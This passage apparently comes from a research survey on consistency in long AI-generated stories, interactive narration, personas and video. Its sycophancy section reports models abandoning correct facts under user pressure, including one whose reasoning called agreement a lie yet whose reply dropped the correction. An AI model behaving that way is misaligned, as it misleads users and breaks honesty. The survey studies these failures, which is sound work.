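Wan and Chen conclude that the advantage grows with length, but the evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself. For DeepSeek, the gap stays between 2.6 and 2.8 up to 50,000 words and then jumps to 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.4. For Luna, it rises from 1.3 at 20,000 words to 2.2 at 100,000, but the confidence intervals (0.4 to 2.1 and 0.9 to 3.5) overlap considerably. If one counts subtypes instead, so that a mistake weighs less when the judge reports it several times, Luna's gap does not grow. It is 0.86 at 20,000 words, 0.74 at 50,000 and 0.88 at 100,000.

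The number of errors also changes surprisingly little between 20,000 and 100,000 words. With the summary it rises by 8% for DeepSeek and 4% for Luna, and with the record it falls slightly. It would rise steeply if a new passage were equally likely to conflict with any earlier one, because the last chapters of the longest novels have nine times as much text before them as the last chapters of the 20,000-word stories. One explanation is that a new chapter depends on only a few earlier facts, such as who is present and what they know, however long the book is. Another is that the judge misses more of the subtle conflicts with distant passages. The planted contradictions were too obvious to reveal this.

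Even at a steady rate, the number of contradictions grows with the length of the story. If the earlier chapters are like the last ones, a 100,000-word novel has between 70 and 120 reported contradictions, including duplicates and false alarms.

### How a fact changes on the way

The stories show how rewriting a summary causes errors. In one fantasy by DeepSeek, a prophecy-stone sings when it meets a chosen hero, which happens in two early chapters. After several rewrites, the stone in the summary hums and "has never sung" for the protagonist. In the next chapter, it sings for what is supposedly the first time since a much earlier event. The fact was lost in paraphrasing, even though the summary was 2,644 words long and had plenty of room for it.

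In a 100,000-word horror story by Luna, characters' birth dates determine who can safely watch a cursed videotape. A personnel file says that Daniel was born on March 14, 1994, but the summary later gives October 17, as does chapter 36. In the last four chapters, the judge reported 25 contradictions in this version and 10 in the version written with the record.

The record can also preserve mistakes. Wan and Chen picked out the 10,000-word story by Luna in which the record did worst compared with the summary. In that story, Bishop Armitage of the first chapter becomes Bishop Haldane a few chapters later. The model wrote the new name into the record and used it from then on. Nothing in the system compares a new entry with the earlier text unless the model looks back, and the model used the correction tool only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average.

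On DeepSeek, the record helps most with the details it stores explicitly. At 100,000 words, it cuts errors per 10,000 words from 1.32 to 0.65 for characters' appearance and from 0.75 to 0.19 for names. But on Luna it makes almost no difference to either (0.79 and 0.80 for appearance, 0.77 and 0.76 for names). Luna's improvement comes from other types of error, such as those about quantities and characters' memories.

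### Is it the record or the rereading?

The two systems differ in more than the form of their notes, because only NSTAgent can reread earlier chapters. To separate the effects, Wan and Chen removed one feature at a time and had DeepSeek write 20,000-word stories:

| Version | Reported contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Full system | 8.35 |
| No record | 9.40 |
| No rereading, searching or correcting | 9.79 |
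| Rewritten summary | 10.92 |

The record and the tools both help, though removing the record hurts slightly less than removing the tools. Without the record, the model looked things up more often (53 times per story instead of 31) but abandoned more plot threads and made more mistakes about earlier events.

Wan and Chen nevertheless attribute the benefit mainly to the record, partly because Luna improves even though it hardly ever searches. But Luna does reread whole chapters, about 28 times in a 100,000-word novel, and they didn't repeat the experiment with Luna. The results are more consistent with the two kinds of memory complementing each other than with the record providing most of the benefit.

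The amount of memory may matter too. At the end of one 110,700-word novel by DeepSeek, the record held 17 characters, 153 events and 6 open promises in about 18,500 words, a sixth of the book's length. The summary in Luna's videotape story was 4,278 words long by chapter 36. It was meant to be compact but had no set length limit. A summary of 18,500 words might do better than the one in this comparison. The larger record is affordable because the provider charges much less for input it has already processed. A 100,000-word novel cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary.

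These densities cannot be compared with those of the original benchmark. DOME, a writing system that stores facts about the story in a network of entities and relations, scored 1.03 when Li and colleagues tested it, but 16.8 with DeepSeek and 11.4 with Luna in the newer tests. The counting rule explains part of this gap, since counting subtypes lowers the newer figures to 9.6 and 6.9. The remaining gap, a factor of roughly seven to nine, comes from some mixture of differences in the judge, its instructions, the prompts and the models doing the writing. The instructions alone can matter a lot. In the chapter-marker test, the judge found about 91% of the confirmed errors when every chapter was marked and 38% when none were.

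### Keeping to the plan

A book can also depart from its plan. The plan might have the detective search the boathouse in chapter 12, but in the chapter itself she interviews the gardener instead. This contradicts nothing in the earlier chapters, but chapter 20 may rely on what she was supposed to find there.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) measured this for a model they built at Pageshift Entertainment. They trained it on about 6,000 public-domain books to turn a request into a plan for the book, then into chapter plans and finally into prose. For 360 requests, they scored how well each chapter followed its plan on a scale from 1 to 7, then rescaled the scores so that 1 became 0% and 7 became 100%.

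The average was 73.1% for chapter 1, 65.4% for chapter 2 and 50.8% for the last chapter evaluated. Chapter 2 is a fairer starting point than chapter 1, because the model derives the plan for chapter 1 directly from the plan for the whole book and writes that chapter before planning the others. From chapter 2 to the last chapter, the score falls from about 4.9 to 4.0 on the original scale. The decline isn't steady, and one chapter in between averaged only 37.2%. If the books differ in their number of chapters, the later averages come from fewer and longer books.

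More of the user's request seems to get lost before the model writes any prose. For original fiction, the short preview of the book scored 93.7% for matching the user's request, but the plan for the whole book scored only 54.2% for matching the preview. A chapter can therefore follow its plan closely and still not be what the user asked for.

This model has only 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may keep to a plan better. Zierstek and colleagues also report that when its output is long enough, the model starts repeating itself and never recovers, even though they trained it on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.

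### Stories that stop too soon

Many models never reach the length at which these problems could arise. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave models the same writing task five times and measured both how close they came to the requested length and how much the results varied. If *μ* is the average length of the five outputs, *σ* their standard deviation and *L* the requested length, the two main scores are

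variation = *σ* / *μ*

length accuracy = 1 − |*μ* − *L*| / *L*, or zero if this is negative.

One task was to write a story of about 20,000 words in 100 sections. LongWriter-8B, a small model trained for long outputs, wrote the most. It averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 2,866, so its variation was 45% and its length accuracy 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after two sections and about 176 words every time, so its variation was only 1.9%. Low variation can therefore mislead, and so can length accuracy, because it uses the average. A model that wrote 50% of the requested length in half its runs and 150% in the other half would score 100%.

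Every model failed to complete tasks with more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a polite closing remark, and others skipped from one of the first sections to the last. He and colleagues prevented much of this without retraining, by blocking the token that ends the text until the final section and making the next section's title more likely once a section was long enough. A small model that had averaged 445 words then wrote 15,651. Stopping early is therefore partly a tendency that can be overridden, but He and colleagues didn't check whether the longer stories contradicted themselves.

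These models are all old, but newer ones have trouble with length too. When Wan and Chen asked for a 10,000-word story in one go, 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts were within 20% of the target, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. A second try usually worked. Writing chapter by chapter makes novel length possible because a program can check each chapter and send it back if it is too short or too long. DeepSeek submitted an average of 81 drafts for the 40 chapters of a 100,000-word novel.

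These checks also affect the consistency scores, because the judge sees only complete stories of the right length. If a model often stopped partway through, its scores would not reflect the many plot threads it left open.

### How reliable are the readers?

Almost every score for long stories depends on a model's judgment. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how good that judgment is by comparing model judges with human experts. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 cases, with texts that average 9,250 tokens (about 6,000 words). The texts include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, long chains of reasoning and creative writing. Depending on the task, the judge scores one text, chooses between two or ranks several.

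The test used seven models as judges, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each judge received the task alone or with a scoring guide, reference material such as a correct answer, or both. On average, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best combination (Qwen3-Max with reference material) reached 67%. For creative writing, where the judge picked the better of two pieces, the average was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

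Judges get no credit when they declare a tie but the experts have a preference, refuse to answer, or run out of context window, so not all of the shortfall is bad judgment. But some of the errors are crude. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in 79% of cases, regardless of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 62% and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. Judges can also mistake breadth for quality. Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a long answer to a chemistry question that covered a lot of general background and spent only a few sentences on what the user had asked. The human score was 5.87.

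Within three of the six datasets, judgments tended to be less accurate for longer texts, but not for creative writing. The creative writing pieces averaged only about 3,500 tokens, so they are weak evidence about novels.

The judges did best when they had something definite to compare a text with. When they checked whether a chain of reasoning reached the correct answer, giving them that answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Looking for contradictions is closer to this task than to choosing the better story, because the judge can use the earlier passage as a reference. LongJudgeBench therefore casts more doubt on model ratings of prose than on reports of contradictions. Wan and Chen also had their judge rate writing quality, and it gave DeepSeek's 100,000-word novels 8.96 out of 10 with the summary and 9.20 with the record. This difference is too small to mean much unless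 human readers confirm it.

Human evaluation has problems of its own. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how papers on long-form text generation describe it. They started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025, used models to find those with human evaluation of long texts, and read 284 of them in full. They noted which of 20 details each one reported, such as how many people took part and what instructions they received.

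The median paper reported 7 of the 20. About half described the instructions, 46% reported how much the evaluators agreed, and 9% gave any statistical measure such as a confidence interval. None calculated in advance how many samples it would need to detect a difference. Among the papers that gave the number of evaluators, the median was three.

These figures are probably generous, because the coders gave a paper credit for any mention of a detail. The coding also wasn't perfectly reliable. Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement between their coders on yes-or-no questions in one place and 73% in another. Only 13 of the 284 papers were about generating stories. The study covered only what papers reported, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators were right, and some careful evaluations may have been described too badly for anyone else to check.

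Human evaluation is also becoming less common. At ACL, one of the conferences in the study, about 66% of the papers on long-form generation included it in 2023 and 44% in 2025.

The main obstacle to having people score novels is time. The 100,000-word comparison alone involved about 200 novels (50 prompts, two systems and two models). At 11 hours each, reading them aloud would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and even a fast silent reader would need months. Wan and Chen used no human readers to score the stories. People can check a sample of the judge's reports much more quickly, but this measures only precision, because the reports don't include the contradictions the judge missed.

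## Do established facts and characters hold when a user steers the text?

When a model writes a novel alone, it can contradict only its own earlier text. In a text game or a long chat, the user also adds to the text and may try to undo what the model has established. Suppose a narrator has said that the only key is inside a locked room. The player can deny this ("I already took the key yesterday"), ask to skip to the villain's arrest, or write that they walk through the locked door. A good narrator would acknowledge the move without accepting it, for example by having the player reach for the key and find an empty pocket.

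Models often fail to keep established facts and characters consistent when a user steers the text. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes narrators that silently rewrite past events or allow impossible jumps in the plot. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench (for "narrative commitment preservation"), measures how long a model can narrate an interactive story before the story contradicts itself.

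### A ledger of facts and a list of commitments

NCP-Bench has 100 worlds, each built from the synopsis of a film such as *Alien* or *Toy Story*. One model narrates and another plays one of the film's characters. Each world has an ordered list of plot steps, 15 on average, and two sets of statements that the narrator must respect.

The fact ledger records what is currently true, including where people are, what they own and what the player's character doesn't know yet. It starts with about 17 facts and changes with the story. When a fact stops being true, the system marks it as negated and leaves it out of later checks, so a captain can leave the bridge without causing a conflict with the ledger, as long as the narrator mentions it.

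Each world has about 12 commitments, which are rules that stay fixed throughout the game. An invariant is a condition that must hold during part of the story, such as a spy remaining undercover until somebody exposes her. An ordering commitment requires one event to come before another, such as an alliance before its betrayal. An achievement is an event that must happen for the game to succeed, such as the player obtaining the evidence.

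### One turn of the audit

At the start of the *Iron Man* world, Tony Stark is at a demonstration site in Afghanistan. According to the ledger, he hasn't started building any powered armor. An ordering commitment also requires him to do forced labor in a workshop before he secretly builds a suit there. The player writes, "I activate my Mark I armor and fly away from the desert base." In Ma and colleagues' example of a failure, the narrator accepts this and describes Stark flying into the night.

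An auditing model first lists the facts this reply would add to or remove from the ledger. It then checks the reply against the ledger, the commitments and the player's input, since a narrator may block an action but must acknowledge it. Here it finds a fact conflict (there is no armor) and a commitment conflict (the forced labor hasn't happened). Auditors sometimes raise false alarms, so a conflict ends the run only after a second, stricter check confirms it.

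If the reply had passed, the system would have updated the ledger, the position in the plot and the status of the commitments, and the player would have taken another turn. A run also ends after 100 turns. It ends successfully if the story fulfils every achievement without a conflict.

As with CED, a minor conflict counts as much as a serious one. In one *Indiana Jones* run, the conflict was that an inflated raft later appeared deflated with no explanation.

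NCP-Bench gives the narrator the current ledger and the commitments at every turn, so it is not mainly a test of memory. The runs are also short compared with the stories in ConStory-Bench. Each reply has a limit of 150 words, so 20 turns contain at most 3,000 words of narration.

### Surviving is not the same as advancing

Ma and colleagues tested six narrators, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the player and the auditor. They instructed the player to look for weaknesses but showed it only what a real player would see.

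| Narrator | Average turns | Plot completed | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Ignored player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

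The last three columns give the share of runs with each type of conflict, and some runs ended with more than one type. GPT-5.2 completed 20 turns without a detected conflict in 42% of the worlds, equivalent to losing about 4% of the remaining runs each turn. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached 100 turns without a detected conflict.

GPT-5.2 lasted longest but completed the smallest share of the plot, about one and a half steps out of 15. Kimi K2.5 got slightly further in under three turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 got furthest, in half as many turns as GPT-5.2. In the *Iron Man* world, GPT-5.2 narrated for 73 turns and reached only one of 13 steps. A narrator that stalls has fewer chances to contradict anything, which may be why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outlasted much stronger ones. If survival is the only measure, a narrator can score well by stalling, much as a very short story can score well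 on CED.

To check that the task is possible, Ma and colleagues had a person narrate *Iron Man* against the same kind of player. The person completed all 13 steps in 19 turns when aiming to finish, and lasted 100 turns and completed five steps when aiming to survive. One person in one world is a weak human baseline, but the result shows that a narrator can finish this story without a conflict. Even the finished story satisfied only 7 of the 12 commitments, so the models' averages of 5–13%, though low, should not be compared with 100%.

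### Cooperative players and a better memory

In two further experiments, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the narrator and GPT-5.4-mini as the auditor. One experiment replaced the hostile player with a cooperative one, and the other kept the hostile player but added HiAgent, which organizes and summarizes the narrator's memory of the game.

| Setup | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Ignored player | Reached 100 turns |
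|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile player | 22.2 | 60% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 9% | 18% | 19% |
| Hostile player, HiAgent | 30.1 | 59% | 4% | 38% | 3% |

Per 100 turns, fact conflicts fall from 2.7 with a hostile player to 1.2 with a cooperative one, and commitment conflicts fall from 1.2 to 0.2. Without adjusting for the number of turns, fact conflicts seem almost as common with a cooperative player, because most runs continue until something goes wrong. The narrator also ignores cooperative players less often per turn than hostile ones, although Ma and colleagues suggest that it ignores cooperative players more often because they give it more to acknowledge.

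Still, most of the cooperative games ended in a conflict, and none fulfilled all the achievements. Some errors may have little to do with players, since the narrators probably know these famous films and sometimes use material too early. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, one narrator had Indiana Jones complain about snakes before the scene that should reveal his phobia.

HiAgent nearly eliminated commitment conflicts, but the narrator ignored the player about twice as often per turn. Ma and colleagues think the summaries replaced concrete actions with more abstract descriptions. If so, the memory kept the plan but lost what the player had just done, a known risk of compaction.

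### How much depends on the auditor?

With GPT-4o-mini as the narrator, three auditors found fact conflicts in 60%, 64% and 67% of runs. They differed more on commitment conflicts (26%, 32% and 41%) and on how much of the plot the narrator had completed (16.6%, 10.6% and 7.7%). No run reached 100 turns or succeeded under the strictest auditor, GPT-5.2, while five did under each of the other two.

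Ma and colleagues also report correlations of at least 0.96 between auditors. But correlating the summary percentages gives nearly the same values, so the reported correlations don't show that the auditors flag the same replies. They compared auditors on only one narrator, which leaves open whether the ranking of the six models would change under another auditor.

Human experts reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed only four of the reported conflicts, all borderline cases about facts that had changed. This is good evidence of precision but little evidence about recall, since the researchers planted no conflicts. A missed conflict can also affect later turns, because the system may write the contradictory statement into the ledger, and the auditor would then treat it as true.

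### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Users can also pressure a model in ordinary conversation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. The benchmark *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) used five-turn conversations and recorded when a model first changed its position and how often it did so. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to 25 turns and used a model to play a user who adapts to each reply but never changes position.

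One simulated user believes that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explains that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it still holds this position firmly at turn 9. At turn 12 it agrees with the user. A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse), where collapse means that the model asserts the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. The benchmark has 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25:

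| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For false facts, these figures include the 2–8% of questions on which the model did not give the correct position in its first reply. Most of the collapses happened later, so a five-turn test would have missed many of them.

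Forgetting doesn't explain most of the failures. The correct fact was still in the model's written reasoning in 83% of the collapses on false facts by DeepSeek and Gemini, and in 50% of Claude's. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the error, but its reply left the correction out. As in NCP-Bench, a model can have the right information available and still contradict it.

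The results depend heavily on how the user is simulated. DeepSeek gave in on 20% of the false facts within five turns when the user followed fixed scripts from the earlier benchmark, compared with 50% when the simulated user adapted. Claude Sonnet 5 played the adaptive user and also judged the replies, including its own. A human checker agreed with its judgments on 88 of 100 turns. The models' positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals but only 22% of plain objections. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals mainly when the model was already wavering.

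The users in SPINE are always wrong, so a model that never changed its position would get a perfect score. A full test of consistency under pressure would also include users who are right.

### Scoring a character turn by turn

A persona is the character or role that a model plays, such as a vampire, a patient tutor or the helpful assistant that chatbots play by default. Persona drift occurs when the model departs from that role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

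The simplest way to measure drift is to have a judge rate every reply. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used scales from 1 to 5 to rate whether a reply fits the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stays in character. A model playing a vampire would lose points on the last scale for saying it is a language model.

A judge can also compare replies with each other. Suppose a simulated patient mentions a sister in reply 3 and claims to be an only child in reply 20. If the instructions don't cover siblings, neither reply violates them. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore scores each reply against both the original instructions and every earlier reply. It also checks whether the model's answers to questions about the persona stay the same.

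*SPASM* (2026) puts such questions to a separate copy of the conversation, so that they don't influence what happens next. If *a*₀ is the embedding of the answers before the conversation and *a*ₜ the embedding at turn *t*, then

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*a*ₜ, *a*₀).

The formula assumes that embeddings change with meaning and not with wording. This may not hold for small facts, because "I have two sons" and "I have three sons" may have very similar embeddings. Separate questions can also miss contradictions that only appear when answers are combined, as *PICon* (2026) points out. For example, a persona might claim to be 30 in one answer and to have left university 25 years ago in another.

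### Does drift build up?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. All three ratings fell over time. The drop was larger when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to their instructions. Larger models drifted less, though all seven models are now old.

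The characters mostly faded into the default assistant. This improved some scores, because the models followed general instructions better and refused more harmful requests. Staying in character isn't always desirable. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested models playing a menacing game character that must respect a player's signals to stop. Two open-weight models carried on regardless, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character. Both are failures, but a single score for staying in character would rank the open-weight models higher.

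Drift also occurs in newer models. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four judges rated the student on 18 symptoms. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a short reminder by 22–27%. Instructions about the specific behaviors that had become too weak or too strong reduced it by 87%.

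The last result is partly due to how success was measured. The model that wrote those instructions was given the differences between the student's current and original ratings on the 18 symptoms, and the experiment then used the same ratings to measure success. The judges also received only the latest four turns, so a student who has already described losing her homework and moves on to lunch may appear to have fewer symptoms, although she hasn't changed.

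Other experiments suggest that apparent gradual drift can be a reaction to the immediate context. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured personas inside three open-weight models by recording their internal activations (the numbers computed while producing a reply) as they responded as the default assistant and in hundreds of other roles. The difference between the average activations for the default assistant and for the other roles gives a direction, the "assistant axis". A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default persona.

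In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant role when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position relative to that role, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Movement away from the role over a conversation could therefore reflect users' messages becoming more personal or philosophical, rather than the model steadily losing its role. These explanations are hard to separate because each user message also responds to the conversation so far.

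*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions such as what their favorite programming language is, either partway through real coding sessions or, to control for length, after equally long meaningless filler text. In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after part of a coding session it might answer "Python". On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

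The difference often appeared at the first snapshot and did not grow steadily, and compaction did not reliably remove it. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect. Technical material seems to cause a switch in tone rather than a slow loss of identity. A short reminder restored the usual tone in nearly all the models measured, though results from control messages suggest that its exact content may not matter much. It's debatable whether naming a favorite language is a failure.

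### Changing at the right time

All of these measures treat the persona as fixed, but characters in novels develop. *ArcANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model plays a character as he or she is at a given point in the story. In the paper's example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle, and agree by a late stage. *SPASM*'s formula would count this development as drift.

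In the benchmark, models answer the same question at each stage of a character's development, and each stage has its own reference answer. A judge scores the action and the reasoning at every stage from 1 to 100, and a separate score covers the whole sequence. Song and colleagues tested six models on 1,754 such questions from five novels. Every model did best when given a description of the character's development up to that chapter, scoring 2.2 to 8.4 points higher than with the best of the alternatives, which included chapter summaries and retrieved passages. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gain was 0.5 points for scenes from the novel, 5.2 for new situations in the same world and 7.7 for situations outside it.

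These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the same process produced both the descriptions and the reference answers. Descriptions of the wrong character gave no such gain, so the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a smaller test, two of three models did almost as well with only the name of the trait and a label for the current stage. Those two apparently benefited more from information about where the character was in the story than from guidance on how to play that stage.

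Good scores at individual stages don't guarantee that the whole sequence develops believably. When Song and colleagues trained a model to match the reference answer at each stage, its single-stage scores from all three judges rose by about nine points. Its score for the whole sequence rose by 5.7 points with one judge but fell by 5.0 and 5.8 with the other two.

ArcANE's questions cover each stage separately, and users can't argue with the character. Song and colleagues leave open whether a model playing the older, forgiving Harry would stay forgiving if a user kept urging him to take revenge.

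## Do people and objects keep their appearance through a long video?

A video has to show a character's whole appearance in every frame, whereas a story mentions her eye colour only a few times. Small differences between frames can add up until she looks like somebody else. This drift is simplest to measure in continuous footage, with no cuts and no places that leave the view and come back.

### How errors feed back into later frames

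Most long-video models extend a clip piece by piece. According to *Reference Forcing* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), LongLive, a small open model, generates about three quarters of a second at a time. While making each new chunk, it can use only the first chunk and the two most recent chunks of the earlier video. A one-minute video takes about 80 chunks.

If a character's red jacket comes out slightly more orange in the twentieth chunk, the next two chunks use that chunk as a reference, so they start from the wrong shade and may add small errors. Training does little to prevent this because LongLive learned to make windows of a few seconds look realistic, and an orange jacket looks as realistic as a red one.

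The first chunk still shows the right colour, but the model divides its attention among the chunks it can see. Giving more attention to the first leaves less for the recent ones, which show how things are moving. According to *Long-Horizon Streaming Video Generation via Hybrid Attention with Decoupled Distillation*, anchoring a video to its first frame can cause repetitive patterns and less varied motion.

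Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies on LongLive. They gave the model a separate path to the first chunk, and they corrected its stored version of a recent chunk to bring the appearance of things back toward the first. They then measured how closely the subject at the end of a one-minute video matched the subject in the first frame, on a scale where 1 means identical. The separate path raised this similarity by 0.044, the correction by 0.034, and both together by 0.097. The correction's effect is good evidence of feedback, because the correction changes only the model's record of its own earlier output.

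*TempoMaster* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the chain by first generating a whole clip at 6 frames a second and then filling in the frames between. The last frames of this sparse version come from the same pass as the first, so they don't inherit errors from a long series of earlier steps.

### The standard score

The most common measure of whether a subject keeps its appearance comes from *VBench* (2023), a benchmark for short clips. An image model called DINO turns each frame into a vector. If *f*ₜ is the vector for frame *t*, scaled to length 1, the score for that frame is

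(*f*ₜ · *f*₁ + *f*ₜ · *f*ₜ₋₁) / 2.

The two products are the frame's cosine similarities to the first frame and to the previous one. The video's "subject consistency" is the average over all frames after the first, usually multiplied by 100. Despite its name, this score describes the whole frame, not a particular person or object.

VBench-Long adapts the measure to longer videos by cutting them into short clips. *Progressive Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, split each one-minute video into thirty two-second clips, applied the measure to each clip, and also compared the clips with one another.

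Such a measure can miss slow drift. Suppose the vector turns by 5 degrees with each frame, always in the same direction. Neighbouring frames have a similarity of cos 5°, or 0.996, so each step looks nearly perfect. After 12 steps the vector has turned by 60 degrees, and its similarity to the start is only 0.5.

The whole sequence scores 0.90 because the average includes the early frames and all the comparisons between neighbouring frames. If we split the sequence into four-frame clips, each clip scores 0.99, since no frame is more than 15 degrees from the first frame of its clip. Only the comparison between clips can then detect the drift, so the result depends on the weight given to that comparison.

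### Still videos score well

A frozen picture would get a perfect score from this formula, and videos that barely move come close. Ma and colleagues used VBench-Long to compare TempoMaster with four other models on videos of 121 and 500 frames. Their table also gives the dynamic degree, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the videos move.

| Model | Dynamic degree, 121 frames | Dynamic degree, 500 frames | Subject consistency, 121 frames | Subject consistency, 500 frames |
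|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 | 32.24 | 21.38 | 97.66 | 98.26 |
| FramePack | 22.87 | 16.82 | 98.24 | 98.68 |
| MMPL | 69.25 | 49.26 | 95.67 | 96.25 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 49.93 | 53.28 | 96.40 | 96.04 |
| TempoMaster | 37.37 | 41.10 | 98.24 | 97.41 |

The longer videos from MAGI-1, FramePack and MMPL had less motion and higher consistency scores, while those from SkyReels-V2 and TempoMaster had more motion and lower scores. Five models is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if less motion raises the score. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that MAGI-1 keeps its subjects more consistent when its videos are four times as long.

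FramePack's score is partly justified. Twenty people rated several models on the same qualities, using a five-point scale. They gave FramePack 3.67 for consistent content, almost the highest rating, but only 2.88 for motion. Its subjects kept their appearance, but they also did little that could have changed it.

In other cases, people disagree with the score altogether. *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* compares seven systems on 30-second videos. CausVid had the highest subject consistency, at 97.36, but 31 participants gave it the second-lowest rating for overall consistency. The paper attributes the high score to oversaturated colours. Stillness is a less likely explanation, because CausVid's videos moved a good deal. Across the seven systems, the rank correlation between the VBench-Long score and the participants' ratings works out at −0.14, so the score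 is a very poor predictor of which systems people found consistent.

### Recent systems score almost the same

Even when the subject consistency score ranks systems correctly, the differences can be tiny. *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports subject consistency scores of 98.95, 98.96 and 99.01 for three systems tested on one-minute videos. On the researchers' own measure of long-range consistency, the same systems scored 89.71, 89.97 and 91.25. Both measures rank the systems in the same order, but the gap between best and worst is 0.06 points on the first and 1.5 on the second.

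Length makes little difference to the score either. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, LongLive scored 97.47 at 30 seconds, 97.33 at 60 and 97.06 at 120. Yet the changes in LongLive's videos can be easy to see. In one example, an astronaut's dark visor becomes transparent, and in another, a woman's face lightens and her shoulder strap widens.

### Following each subject separately

DynSC-Eval, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, evaluates each subject instead of the whole frame. One program detects the subjects, and another outlines each one and follows it from frame to frame. If someone walks into the picture after 40 seconds, the method compares her later appearance with how she looked when she arrived, because she isn't in the video's first frame.

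The distance between two appearances of a subject is 1 minus the embedding similarity of the cut-out pictures. In the example of the vector that turns by 5 degrees, neighbouring frames are 0.004 apart and the two ends are 0.5 apart. DynSC-Eval uses these distances in six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spike rate | Share of subjects with at least one sudden inconsistency | Short |
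| Event rate | Sudden inconsistencies per 100 seconds of tracked subjects | Short |
| Mean adjacent drift | Average distance between neighbouring moments | Short |
| Endpoint drift | Distance between the start and end of a track | Long |
| Mean reference drift | Average distance from the start of the track | Long |
| Worst-frame drift | Largest distance from the start of the track | Long |

A sudden inconsistency can be a subject appearing from nowhere, a subject vanishing, or a jump in appearance with a distance of more than 0.35. The "start" and "end" of a track are each an average of four frames, so one odd frame doesn't determine the result. Tracks shorter than 16 frames count only toward the short-term metrics.

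The rules exclude subjects who enter or leave at the edge of the picture. But someone who steps out from behind a bus in the middle of the picture might count as a sudden appearance, and a tracker could confuse two football players who run past each other. Some reported inconsistencies may therefore be errors by the detector or tracker.

### A test with planted errors

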